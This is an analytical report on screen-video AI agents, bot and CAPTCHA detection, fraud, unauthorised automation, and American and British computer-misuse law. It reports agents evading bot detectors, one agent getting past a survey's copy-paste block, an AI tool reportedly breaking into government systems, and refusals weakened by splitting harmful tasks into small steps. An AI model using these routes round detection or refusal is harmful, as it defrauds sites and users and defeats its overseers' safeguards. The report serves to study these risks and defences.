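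Web agents are harder to detect when they are built to evade detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to stress-test defences. It gained access to pages in 89% of cases on an 80-task test, and published detectors accepted it as human, although the timing between its actions still differed from people's.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that people solved 93.3% of puzzles across 20 modern types, and that every AI agent tested fell far short. A year later, one model came close to the human score on a different set of puzzles, but the others were still well below it.

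*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in order. It then repeated eight of the types, this time also requiring the recorded clicks and drags to be consistent with someone actually solving the puzzle for the answer to count.

| | Ten types, answer only | Eight types, answer only | Eight types, answer and actions |
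|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Claude's success rate on the slider puzzle fell from 98% to 10%. It identified the piece's correct position but did not move the piece there in an acceptable way. Harder versions of five puzzle types also reduced its average success rate to 62%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so current agents may score higher.

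The extra condition tests roughly what screen-video models learn from their training data. FDM-1 can already make continuous movements, so it might get past many of these checks if paired with a language model that solves the puzzle. Nobody has published a test of this pairing. Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for acceptable actions, and commercial CAPTCHA providers may use stricter or looser ones.

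Simpler checks on behaviour fail more easily. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes 270 attempts by three browser agents to fill in online surveys, which often pay people for each response. One version of the survey blocked copying and pasting, but Claude's agent got past the block by typing its answers. Google's Gemini agent refused to complete the basic version because the consent form asked for authentic human responses. This refusal protected a survey that had no defence of its own, but someone running an open-weight model could remove such a safeguard.

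### What false positives cost

As with cheating in games, even an accurate detector can accuse more people than bots when bots are rare. Let b be the share of sessions that come from bots, r the share of bots that the detector catches, and f the share of people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged sessions that belong to people is

f(1 − b) / [ f(1 − b) + rb ]

A shop with a million sessions a month might use a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. The 1% is realistic for a good detector. Two of the three-way classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues tested misclassified 0.7% and 1.5% of people, though those people all came from a single dataset.

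| Share of sessions from bots | Bots caught | People flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

For blocking visitors, the same detector is almost useless in the first row and very good in the last. A site can therefore act on weaker evidence when it is under heavy attack than when it faces few attacks.

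Whether blocking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each bot does. Suppose that in the middle row, one in ten of the flagged people would have made a purchase that earned the shop $20. Blocking them all costs the shop $19,800, or about $2.08 for each bot stopped. That is worth paying to stop bots that empty customers' accounts, but not bots that only add fake followers.

The shop could instead ask flagged visitors for a code from their phone. If this takes half a minute, the 9,900 people lose about 80 hours in total, but most can still buy. The shop could also require a second detector to agree before it blocks anyone. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the shop would block only 99 people, along with 9,025 bots.

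Behavioural tests that mistake people for bots are likely to mistake the same people repeatedly. A password manager fills in boxes without key presses, as some of Wang and colleagues' agents did. Someone who uses a screen reader or dictation software may never move the mouse. People who use these tools could fail every behavioural test on every site, so the average error rate can be low even when the problem is serious for a small group.

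### Would a model trained on people look human?

Screen-video models trained by behaviour cloning copy human timing, but human-like movements alone do not make a model indistinguishable from a person. Its whole session would also have to look human, including how it arrives at a site, reads, makes choices, corrects mistakes and leaves.

The worry that screen-video models will evade detection is reasonable for single movements. Wang and colleagues recognised agents partly by their jumping cursors, and Choudhary and colleagues by missing pointer events. Both signs come from the way those agents deliver a click. A model like FDM-1 outputs the small movements leading up to the click, and Standard Intelligence runs it over a remote desktop instead of through a browser-control tool. The high detection rates for current agents are therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would catch a screen-video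 model.

Evidence from longer behaviour, by contrast, suggests that AI models can still be distinguished from people. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to people and to three leading AI models. On 13 tasks, the models scored about as well as people. A classifier given only the scores on those tasks was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC rose to 0.88 when the classifier was given data on how participants reached their scores, such as whether they clicked through the squares of a CAPTCHA in order.

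The researchers then trained language models to copy people's choices in three of the tasks, including one in which players repeatedly draw cards from four decks with different risks. The classifier classified 42% of the trained models' runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the leading models without this training. The figure was only 17% when a model was tested on a task it had not trained on.

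Models were also trained to match the exact habits the classifier measured, such as how often people stay with a deck after winning. The classifier accepted 66% of those runs, but again only 20% on other tasks. Copying falls short partly because small deviations add up over a run, even when each choice is plausible.

These three tasks used text and involved no mouse movement, so the percentages cannot be applied to screen-video models. Three of the four researchers also work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in showing that people remain distinguishable. But *CogArena* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with agents that take part in psychological experiments through a browser. The agents could complete an experiment without showing the patterns that decades of research have found in people.

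A fraudster who trains a model on recordings of honest customers has examples of people opening one account, but none of someone opening 50 under different names. The model might move the mouse convincingly in every session but take the same route through the site each time, never stop to look up a postcode, and never come back the next day. The fraudster would need more data or programming to add variety, and the shared cards and network addresses would still connect the accounts.

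### Recognising one particular person

Someone who takes over an account may have to imitate its owner, which is harder than passing as human. Some security systems compare a user's mouse movements with those from earlier sessions. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) tested whether information about the screen improves this comparison in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*.

Researchers divided recordings from four public datasets, each with 10 to 28 users, into stretches of 125 mouse movements. They turned each stretch into an image and trained image-recognition models to identify the user. One version of the images showed only the shape and speed of the movements, while the other also showed their position on the screen. Neither version showed what was on the screen, so the models could not tell a movement towards a button from one across an empty page.

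Adding the position usually helped. For the image type that worked best overall, it cut the equal error rate (the error rate when the system is set to reject the owner as often as it accepts someone else) from 10.9% to 4.9% in one dataset and from 8.8% to 6.2% in another. Some of the gain may come from recognising a user's monitor or open program instead of the user. But everyone in the second dataset had the same mouse and monitor, so the equipment cannot explain that improvement.

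The advantage disappeared for impostors whose movements the system had never seen, as is normal when a stranger steals a password. Position made the results worse in nine of 12 comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant. (The paper's text gives the number as 12, but its table shows three improvements.) Even the best version had an error rate of 12.7% against these strangers, compared with 5.2% when the impostors were other users from the training data.

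A model trained on screen video from thousands of people would have no special ability to imitate one of them. A thief might train it further on recordings of an account's owner, but no published test shows whether that would work. A system that wrongly rejects one owner in eight would annoy many customers, so banks would do better to ask for a second proof of identity when mouse movement doesn't match the owner's than to rely on mouse movement alone.

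The study also shows that behavioural detection reduces users' privacy. If 125 mouse movements are often enough to identify one user among about two dozen, a site that stores such data to catch bots also holds a rough biometric record of its customers.

### Signed agents, proof of personhood and account limits

Many web agents work for honest customers, so detecting an agent does not prove fraud. Whether a site may refuse a customer's agent is a separate legal dispute. If human-like models make behaviour less informative, sites could rely on other evidence about who is visiting and what they are allowed to do.

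Agents could identify themselves to websites. Wang and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests and the site checks it against a public key. This makes it hard for a fraudster to impersonate a well-known company's agent. But signing is voluntary, and four of the seven agents in their study did not use it. A fraudster would leave out the signature and claim to be a person, so the site would still have to rely on behavioural detection.

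A signature that identifies only the agent's provider reveals little about the customer, but for a site to hold someone responsible for a false claim, the provider must keep records linking each visit to a user. A separate key for each user would let sites recognise that user everywhere. Someone who runs an open model at home has no provider to sign for it, so a site that admits only signed agents would shut out honest hobbyists as well.

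Proof of personhood would give each person one credential to show to sites, so they would not need a new phone number or email address each time. Cryptography can let people prove they hold a credential without revealing their name. Somebody still has to check that each applicant is a real person who has not registered before, usually with identity papers or a biometric scan. A leak of those records would be much worse than a leak of phone numbers, and people without papers might lose access to ordinary services.

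Fraudsters could also buy or rent credentials. The phone numbers in the SIM-card case were registered to real people, and Elite Events used its employees' names. Photo ID rules seem to have made fake accounts more expensive in Japan and Australia, but fraudsters can still buy verifications there. A credential also doesn't prove who is at the keyboard, since its owner could sign in and then let a model take over.

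Websites can limit what each customer may do without determining whether the customer is human. A seller that allows six tickets per buyer can enforce the rule against people, scripts and models alike. To do this, the seller has to compare cards, phone numbers and addresses to work out which accounts belong to the same buyer, which means collecting more data about everyone. Elite Events allegedly defeated this kind of comparison with virtual cards and proxies. Stricter comparison would also flag families who share a card or an internet connection.

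Limits on each account need less personal data and work much like the trading limits in online games. A marketplace can hold a new seller's payments for two weeks, and a social network can restrict how many messages an account sends in its first days. With these limits, a fake account that cost ten cents earns less money and takes longer to earn it.

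## Operating software without permission

A ticket limit does little against someone with one genuine account or a computer that is already logged in, though it can stop a stranger with 75 accounts. An intruder might use a model to operate programs on a computer they have broken into. A customer might use an agent on a service that forbids agents. An employee might automate work that the employer expects a person to do. The harm ranges from theft to breach of contract, and different defences work in each case.

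### Intruders on someone else's computer

People who break into a computer can usually do a lot of damage without a model. They can run commands, copy files with a script, or watch the screen through remote-access software and move the mouse themselves. A script copies a whole mailbox much faster than a model could by opening messages one at a time.

A model becomes useful to an intruder when a program can only be operated through its on-screen interface. Suppose a small firm pays its suppliers through an old accounting package. To change a supplier's bank details, an intruder would have to find the right menu by hand, and could do this at only a few firms at a time. A model could do it at many firms at once, using computers that the firms' banks already recognise. However, it would have to navigate a different package at each firm. Standard Intelligence's published tests of FDM-1 cover skills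 such as typing, hitting targets and 3D design, but do not measure this ability.

Some barriers remain after an intruder breaks into a computer. By default, Windows shows requests for administrator rights on a protected desktop that ordinary programs can neither see nor click. On a Mac, a program needs the user's permission to record the screen or control other programs. An intruder with full control of the machine may get past both, so confirmations outside the computer are more reliable. If a bank sends the details of each new payee to the owner's phone for confirmation, or a firm requires a second employee to approve payments, the model cannot complete the payment using only the computer it controls.

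Criminals have reportedly used AI agents to break into computer systems, though not necessarily by operating a screen. 商傳媒's *美法院限縮 CFAA 對 AI 工具適用範圍 亞馬遜控 Perplexity 案判決受矚* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Glen Deskin of the security company Check Point. By his account, one person gave an AI tool about a thousand instructions. The tool then created more agents, carried out thousands more instructions, and broke into several Mexican government agencies to steal citizens' records.

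The account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells defences. It does not mention screenshots, clicks or typing, and an agent that only issued commands could have done everything it describes. It is therefore some evidence of harm from AI agents in general, but not of harm from screen control.

### Customers whose agents a service forbids

A customer may be free to use a shop's website but not to let software use it for them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product.

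Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and ignores the personalisation on Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because Meta keeps them in secure storage that Muse can use but not read.

Screen control lets AI shopping agents operate without the shop's cooperation. One example is the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. A model trained on screen video could do the same with smoother mouse movements, which might make it harder to recognise.

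A login does not stop an agent from using a shop that wants to keep agents out, because the customer has a valid password and wants the agent to use the account. Asking the customer to confirm a purchase protects them from an agent that orders the wrong thing, but it does not protect the shop, because the customer will confirm. The shop has to recognise and block the agent, or enforce its terms against the customer or the agent's developer.

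The shopper's interests are also at stake. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's view that Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. A shopper who wants the cheapest suitable kettle may be glad to have an agent that ignores adverts.

### Employees who automate more than they may

Suppose an insurance clerk is allowed to approve claims up to a certain amount after reading them. The clerk could record the screen, keyboard and mouse for a few weeks, fine-tune a model on the recordings, and leave it to approve claims overnight. The clerk would not need a labelling model, because the recordings contain the real inputs. The clerk also would not need help from the IT department or the software's maker.

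Ordinary scripts could do part of this, but they break when the software changes. Han and colleagues compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular phone apps, and only 44% of the tasks had exactly the same steps in both. In the rest, the update added or removed steps, renamed buttons, or changed where the task began. A model that looks at the screen can adapt to some of these changes, but not all. Three fine-tuned models that received correct instructions for the old version completed noticeably fewer tasks on the new one.

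The model might also copy the clerk's clicks without the judgement behind them. If the clerk approved nearly every claim in the recordings, the model could reach a low training loss by learning that a claim usually ends with a click on "approve". Each approval would appear in the insurer's records under the clerk's name, as if a person had read the claim.

The clerk's permissions limit the model too. It cannot open files that are off limits to the clerk's account, or approve a payment above the clerk's limit. Requiring a second approver still works, unless that person has also left the job to a model. The insurer can block unapproved programs on its computers, and its records might show approvals at three in the morning or at an implausibly steady pace. A clerk who runs the model only during office hours would be harder to catch.

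A customer could use a model to exceed a software licence. The licence might allow one person to work eight hours a day, while the model could use it day and night for a whole department. The software would record one valid login, so its maker would have to rely on usage limits and the contract.

### The bug in the mock bank

Intruders and legitimate software testers need some of the same skills. FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many varied or unexpected inputs. The aim is to reach many different states of the program, such as a transfer form with an amount entered but no recipient. Bugs often appear after combinations of actions that the programmers did not expect, such as going back a page after confirming a payment.

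Many fuzzing tools send inputs directly to a program's code or programming interface. A model that uses the keyboard and mouse can test the screens that customers see without access to the code. This helps a bank find errors before its customers do, but it would also help an attacker find them.

The demonstration is weak evidence that FDM-1 could steal from a real bank. One bug in one mock app does not show how often the model finds bugs, or whether it finds more than existing tools would in the same time. Real banks also have fraud teams, transfer limits and systems that lock an account after strange behaviour. An attacker trying thousands of odd combinations on a live site would attract attention.

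To profit from a bug they have found, an attacker still has to understand what it does, repeat it with real money, and move the money somewhere the bank cannot recover it. The demonstration supports the narrower claim that a model trained on screen video can explore an interface widely enough to reach a state the interface's makers had not intended.

### Why refusal depends on language

Developers can train a language-based agent to decline harmful requests. If someone tells it to empty a stranger's bank account, the purpose is clear before the agent clicks anything. A model that only predicts keyboard and mouse inputs receives no such instruction, and a half-completed transfer looks the same whether the person behind it is the account holder, a relative with permission or a thief.

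Even language-based agents often fail to refuse harmful tasks when the request sounds innocent. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 hand-written tasks in a simulated Linux desktop. Every instruction is harmless in itself, and the danger comes from the agent's environment or from the result of the task. For example, the agent may be asked to log in to a website that is a phishing page, or to forward a document that contains confidential passwords.

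The agents tried each task three times. The researchers counted a task as harmful if, in at least one attempt, the agent caused a harm they had specified in advance.

| Share of tasks with a harmful result | All 300 tasks | Data theft (25 tasks) | Fraud and forgery (19 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.0% | 44.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 92.0% | 42.1% |
| OpenCUA-72B (open weights) | 97.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
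| GPT-5 planning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicking | 92.7% | 100% | 89.5% |

The rates count the worst of three attempts, so they are higher than the risk in a single attempt. Anthropic has since released newer models. But the gap between the agents is large, and none of the open-weight agents that the researchers tested on their own explicitly refused any task.

Refusal worked much better when the request itself was openly harmful. When Ding and colleagues rewrote their instructions to be openly malicious, the rate of harmful results dropped substantially. On OS-Harm, an older test that includes openly harmful requests, the two Claude models' rates of harmful results were only about 9%.

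When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started work, they rarely reconsidered, even when harmful content appeared later. In some cases Claude 4.5 Opus recognised the problem and carried on. For example, it identified one website as a betting and gambling site, then wrote a trading strategy guide for it.

Dividing a task into small steps weakened refusal further. A step such as "Type the username" sounds harmless whatever the username is for. The researchers selected 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone, but had never refused when another model planned the work and gave it one piece at a time. On a repeat test with the original instructions, 27.9% of these tasks ended in harm. When Sonnet received the planner's list of steps instead, the rate rose to 79.1%. When Sonnet tried to reconstruct the original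 request from the steps and acted on the result, the rate was 86.1%.

The planner also blocked fewer tasks when it gave instructions in smaller steps. In a test on 80 tasks, GPT-5 blocked 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once, but only five when it handed over two actions at a time. In a system that combines a language-based planner with a fast screen-video model, the ability to refuse will therefore probably depend mostly on whether the planner sees the whole task.

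### How training can teach an agent to stop

Training can make an agent much safer with a small loss of ability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can process images, on 2,199 examples of ordinary computer tasks, 460 examples in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the job, and 81 examples in which it refused. The hazards included fake pop-ups, phishing pages and malicious instructions hidden in documents.

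The researchers measured ability with OSWorld, the older test of everyday computer tasks, and safety by the share of OS-BLIND tasks that did not end in harm. All the versions below had the same amount of training, except the original and the last.

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND tasks without harm |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
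| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the improvement, although they make up only 3% of the examples. Kang and colleagues infer that the original model could already refuse in words, but that ordinary training on computer tasks had given it no examples of when to stop. The measure also counts a model as avoiding harm when it fails at the task. Such failures cannot explain much of the gain, because the version trained only on ordinary tasks was about equally capable and avoided harm in just 6.7% of cases.

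A developer who wants the highest score on ordinary tasks has a small incentive to leave the refusals out of the training data. Without them, the model completed 53.2% of OSWorld tasks instead of 49.7%. Replacing the examples of avoided hazards with more refusals reduced completion to 43.2% and did not make the model safer.

These results do not carry over to a model trained only on screen video. Qwen3.5-9B could already read a request and relate it to what was on the screen, and the 81 examples built on that ability. FDM-1 has no language model. It could stop acting, but behaviour cloning would teach it to do so only where people in the recordings had stopped. Recordings of people who begin a fraud and then decide to stop must be rare, and the model could hardly distinguish them from recordings of ordinary pauses.

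Some safety tools for language-based agents also need written reasoning. MirrorGuard monitors an agent's written reasoning alongside the screen and rewrites the reasoning when it detects a risk. In Ding and colleagues' tests on 50 especially difficult tasks, it reduced one agent's rate of harmful results from 100% to 24%. It also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. MirrorGuard would have no written reasoning to monitor or rewrite if it were used with FDM-1.

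A company that runs a screen-video model for its customers could still ask them to state their purpose, restrict the model to approved programs, or use a separate model to monitor the screen for bank pages and password boxes. Nobody has published results for these safeguards with FDM-1, and they would work only while the company controlled the model.

The boundary is likely to shift if developers add language to these models, because a model that understands a request could in principle learn to decline it. Researchers would have to test whether it does, since a model can follow an instruction such as "press the red button", as Open-P2P can, without understanding fraud.

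### American law: Van Buren and Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. An intruder who breaks into an accounting system violates it whether a person or an AI model then operates the software.

The law is less strict with employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. As Ropes & Gray explain, the court held that people exceed their access if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not if they are allowed to access the information and use it for an improper purpose.

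The clerk whose model opens only permitted claims would therefore probably not violate the CFAA, even if the employer forbids automation. The employer could still dismiss the clerk or sue for breach of contract. If the model opened a restricted folder, a court would have to decide whether the clerk intended it, because the CFAA covers only intentional access.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over AI agents that customers use on Amazon. Before the release of the Comet browser, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the shop, and Perplexity declined to make Comet's assistant identify itself. In March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law, and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order during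 the appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that Comet's assistant is a tool. Because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged the court to reach this result, welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

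The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin, relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the appeals court. The allegation is unproven, but it could matter because the ruling depended on whose computers had contacted Amazon.

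Two products that use the same screen-video model could carry different legal risks, depending on whose computer runs them. Open-P2P can run on a player's own computer, which resembles the arrangement that the court accepted. Standard Intelligence tests FDM-1 on virtual desktops in the cloud. If a company offered such desktops to customers, its own machines would contact the shop's site, and a court could well decide that the company had accessed it.

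Contract law can also be expensive for developers. The analytics company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn did not violate the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that users may also be at legal risk, because they could break the law through ordinary browsing if websites can attach legal penalties to any rule they write. But websites also need some way to enforce a clear refusal.

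### A broader rule in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in some respects. A person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function intending to gain access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. Someone who starts a model causes a computer to perform a function, whether their own machine or somebody else's contacts the target. Perplexity's argument that only the user's browser had contacted Amazon would probably be less useful under this wording.

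British law can also be stricter than American law with employees. In the 1999 extradition case of a man named Allison, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee in Florida who could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to work only on those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on information that accomplices used to withdraw money with forged cards. The Lords held that permission to view some accounts did not authorise her to view others of the same kind. An American court applying *Van Buren* might give more weight to her ability to open the accounts.

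A British clerk whose model opened claims assigned to colleagues could therefore be at legal risk even if the software allowed it, as long as the clerk knew the model would open them. The law is less clear when a clerk or shopper has permission to see everything the model opens but not to use a model. The act requires consent from whoever is entitled to control access, but does not specify whether a ban on agents in a website's terms is enough to withdraw that consent.

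## Whether training only on gameplay reduces the risk

Developers can also limit what a model learns. Several published screen-video models learned from recordings of games, which contained no mailboxes, bank pages or claim forms. If this training made a model useless for office software, a developer could publish it without helping anyone commit fraud, although it could still help people cheat in games.

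### Why developers chose games

Choi and colleagues say they recorded gameplay mainly because it covers many kinds of behaviour and contains little private information, so many people can contribute recordings and researchers can share them. A month of recorded office work would show a person's letters, their customers' names and perhaps their bank balance. They chose gameplay for the YouTube videos partly because it is abundant, players share it willingly, and its frame rates and on-screen displays are fairly consistent.

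None of these reasons concerns misuse. The group claims in its ethics statement that focusing on games helps reduce misuse, but none of its experiments tests this.

*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team, presents games as a route to general computer use. The team trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of gameplay, then added examples of programming, online research and ordinary desktop and web tasks. They hoped that games would teach the model quick reactions and visual understanding, and that the other examples would make it "a general computer-use agent".

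### What gameplay leaves out

Gameplay teaches a model little of what fraud requires. Most games involve little reading, and hardly any require the player to type a name and address accurately. Open-P2P, the model from Yue and colleagues, shrinks the screen to 192 by 192 pixels, which makes most forms illegible. The players who recorded its training data were also told to leave out lobbies and waiting periods, so the recordings contain few menus and settings pages, the parts of a game that most resemble office software.

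NitroGen, the gamepad model from Magne and colleagues, is further from being able to do office work. Someone could connect its button and joystick outputs to a mouse cursor and an on-screen keyboard, but the model has never learned to use either. It also takes in only one image at a time, so it would have no record of what it had entered on the previous page. According to its model card, it is less effective even in games that rely heavily on a mouse and keyboard.

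Models trained only on gameplay are also weak at following instructions. *Game-TARS* compares several models on Minecraft tasks that involve crafting and moving items in the game's menus. STEVE-1, an older model that takes written instructions but was trained only for Minecraft, completed 3.2% of the tasks. A version of Game-TARS that started from an open vision-language model (a language model that can also process images) and was then trained only on games completed 39.1%. The two models differ in size and training data, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the language model. The gap still suggests that much of the ability to follow instructions came from the starting model rather than from gameplay.

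A model described as "trained only on gameplay" can still be built on one pretrained on other data. Yue and colleagues trained their main network from scratch, but Choi and colleagues started from InternVL3-1B, an open vision-language model with a billion parameters, so their model may contain a good deal of information about text and ordinary software that did not come from their game recordings.

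A model trained on gameplay can perform poorly even on an unfamiliar game. Choi and colleagues' labelling model, when trained without examples from either game, got 48% of key events right in Battlefield 6 and 28% in Ogu and the Secret Forest, a two-dimensional adventure. An insurer's website differs from the training games far more than another shooter does. However, these figures measure how well a model infers past key presses, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model that acts would perform in new software.

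### How much carries over after further training

All of this applies to the models as published, but a fraudster could fine-tune one on recordings of the software they want to operate. The effect of the game training would then depend on how much it helped the model learn to use that software.

Magne and colleagues tested whether training on other games helps a model learn a new one. For each of two games, they left the game out of NitroGen's training data, then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of recorded play from it. They also trained a model of the same design from scratch on the same recordings, with the same computing budget. The fine-tuned model completed an average of 10% more tasks than the one trained from scratch in a top-down roguelike, and 25% more in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain could mean completing 44% of tasks instead of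 40%.

The gain also depended on the task. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, it was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks that depended on that game's own rules. The abstract gives only the highest figure, "up to 52%". The 5% may be a better estimate for office software, because using a claims system depends largely on rules specific to that system, such as which box accepts a policy number and what happens after a user clicks "submit".

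Choi and colleagues' labelling model had similarly uneven results. After further training on Battlefield 6, it reached 59% accuracy, slightly below the 62% of a specialist model for that game. In Ogu, further training made no real difference, but the general model was more than twice as accurate as the specialist. Earlier training may matter most when examples of the new program are scarce, as they were for Ogu.

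The most surprising transfer is from games to robot arms. Choi and colleagues trained InternVL3-1B on 259 hours of people's recorded play, then on robot demonstrations, and compared it with the same model trained on the demonstrations alone. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) used 223 hours of the same collection but started from a model already built for robots. Both teams tested their models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four groups.

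| LIBERO tasks completed | Choi and colleagues, without games | With games | Zhou and colleagues, without games | With games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (objects in different places) | 94.4% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Object (different objects) | 97.0% | 98.4% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Goal (different goals) | 93.6% | 98.6% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Long (several steps) | 54.2% | 93.6% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
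| All | 84.8% | 96.6% | 85.9% | 90.6% |

Both overall scores rose, but the gains came from different tasks. In the first study, more than four fifths of the gain came from the long tasks. In the second, long tasks contributed little, and most of the gain came from the spatial and object groups. If games taught one particular skill that robots need, such as pursuing a goal over many steps, the gains in the two studies should be more alike. The different starting models may explain part of the discrepancy, since Zhou and colleagues' model was already much better at long tasks.

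Results varied even more between individual tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, game training improved the robot's results on 24 of the 40 tasks, worsened them on 10 and made no difference on six. The robot put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts with game training, compared with 14 without it. Its successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that the game-trained model received 12,400 additional training updates. Some of its gain might have come from the extra training, regardless of the data used. The same doubt applies to Choi and colleagues' comparison, in which only one of the two models had an extra stage of training.

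Adding more gameplay improved results on one robotics test and worsened them on another. When Choi and colleagues added 1,055 hours of YouTube play with inferred labels, the score on LIBERO, which tests handling objects, fell from 96.6% to 92.2%. The same addition raised the score on a robot navigation test from 75.3% to 83.3%, while the recorded play alone had made no difference. The researchers suggest that handling objects requires precise examples and that finding a route benefits more from variety.

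These results are good evidence that game training can help with a very different task, but weaker evidence that it can help with office software. Choi and colleagues think the transfer works because games link images to actions, require players to pursue goals over time, and come in many varieties. All three would help a model fill in a form, but none would teach it to read the form, a skill the robots did not need.

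### Office software is easy to add

A developer who publishes only game recordings may still publish the tools for making other kinds. Choi and colleagues' recorder runs on an ordinary gaming PC and captures the screen at 60 images a second, along with sound, key presses, mouse movements and the state of each window. They note that it can record web browsing and office programs just as well. Fourteen people used it to record 335 hours of play in a month. A few people could record a similar amount of form-filling in a few months, and using invented names on the forms would avoid privacy concerns.

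Fraudsters may not need to record anything, because other developers have already trained models on work software. *VideoAgentTrek* and *Watch and Learn* did this with tutorial videos. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best language-based agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, well above the human score.

*Video2GUI* (2026), which trained a vision-language model on interface recordings taken from video, helps show what a model trained only on games would lack. The researchers removed parts of the training to see which abilities suffered. Without practice at locating named items on the screen, the model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests that ability, fell from 56.9% to 49.8%. Without training on whole sequences of actions, its success rate on multi-step phone tasks fell from 31.9% to 24.1%, but it remained competitive at locating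 items. The two abilities are therefore partly separate. Games offer plenty of practice with sequences of actions but little with finding labelled items, such as the "date of loss" box on a form.

FDM-1's driving test used less than an hour of examples, which might seem to show that game skills transfer quickly. Standard Intelligence reports that at the start of fine-tuning, the model predicted the right choice of arrow key (left, right or neither) half the time, much more often than a version with the same video encoder but no training on internet video. FDM-1 also improved faster than that version as the data increased.

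This result comes from a model trained on mixed screen video rather than gameplay alone. The company says the video included film editing, programming streams and video games. Games may have contributed a lot to the result, since driving games often use arrow keys for steering, but the company did not test this by training one version without games and another on games alone. The test does suggest that a broadly trained model can learn a simple new task from very few examples, though choosing among three keys is much simpler than completing an insurance claim.

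### The missing desktop test

The obvious test is to give a game-trained model some desktop tasks. *Game-TARS* comes close to this. Its developers reported that it did well in Minecraft, browser games, the shooter Doom and a simple 3D simulator, but the main results include no test on ordinary desktop software. A good desktop score would not have shown what games alone can teach, because the full model had also trained on desktop and web tasks.

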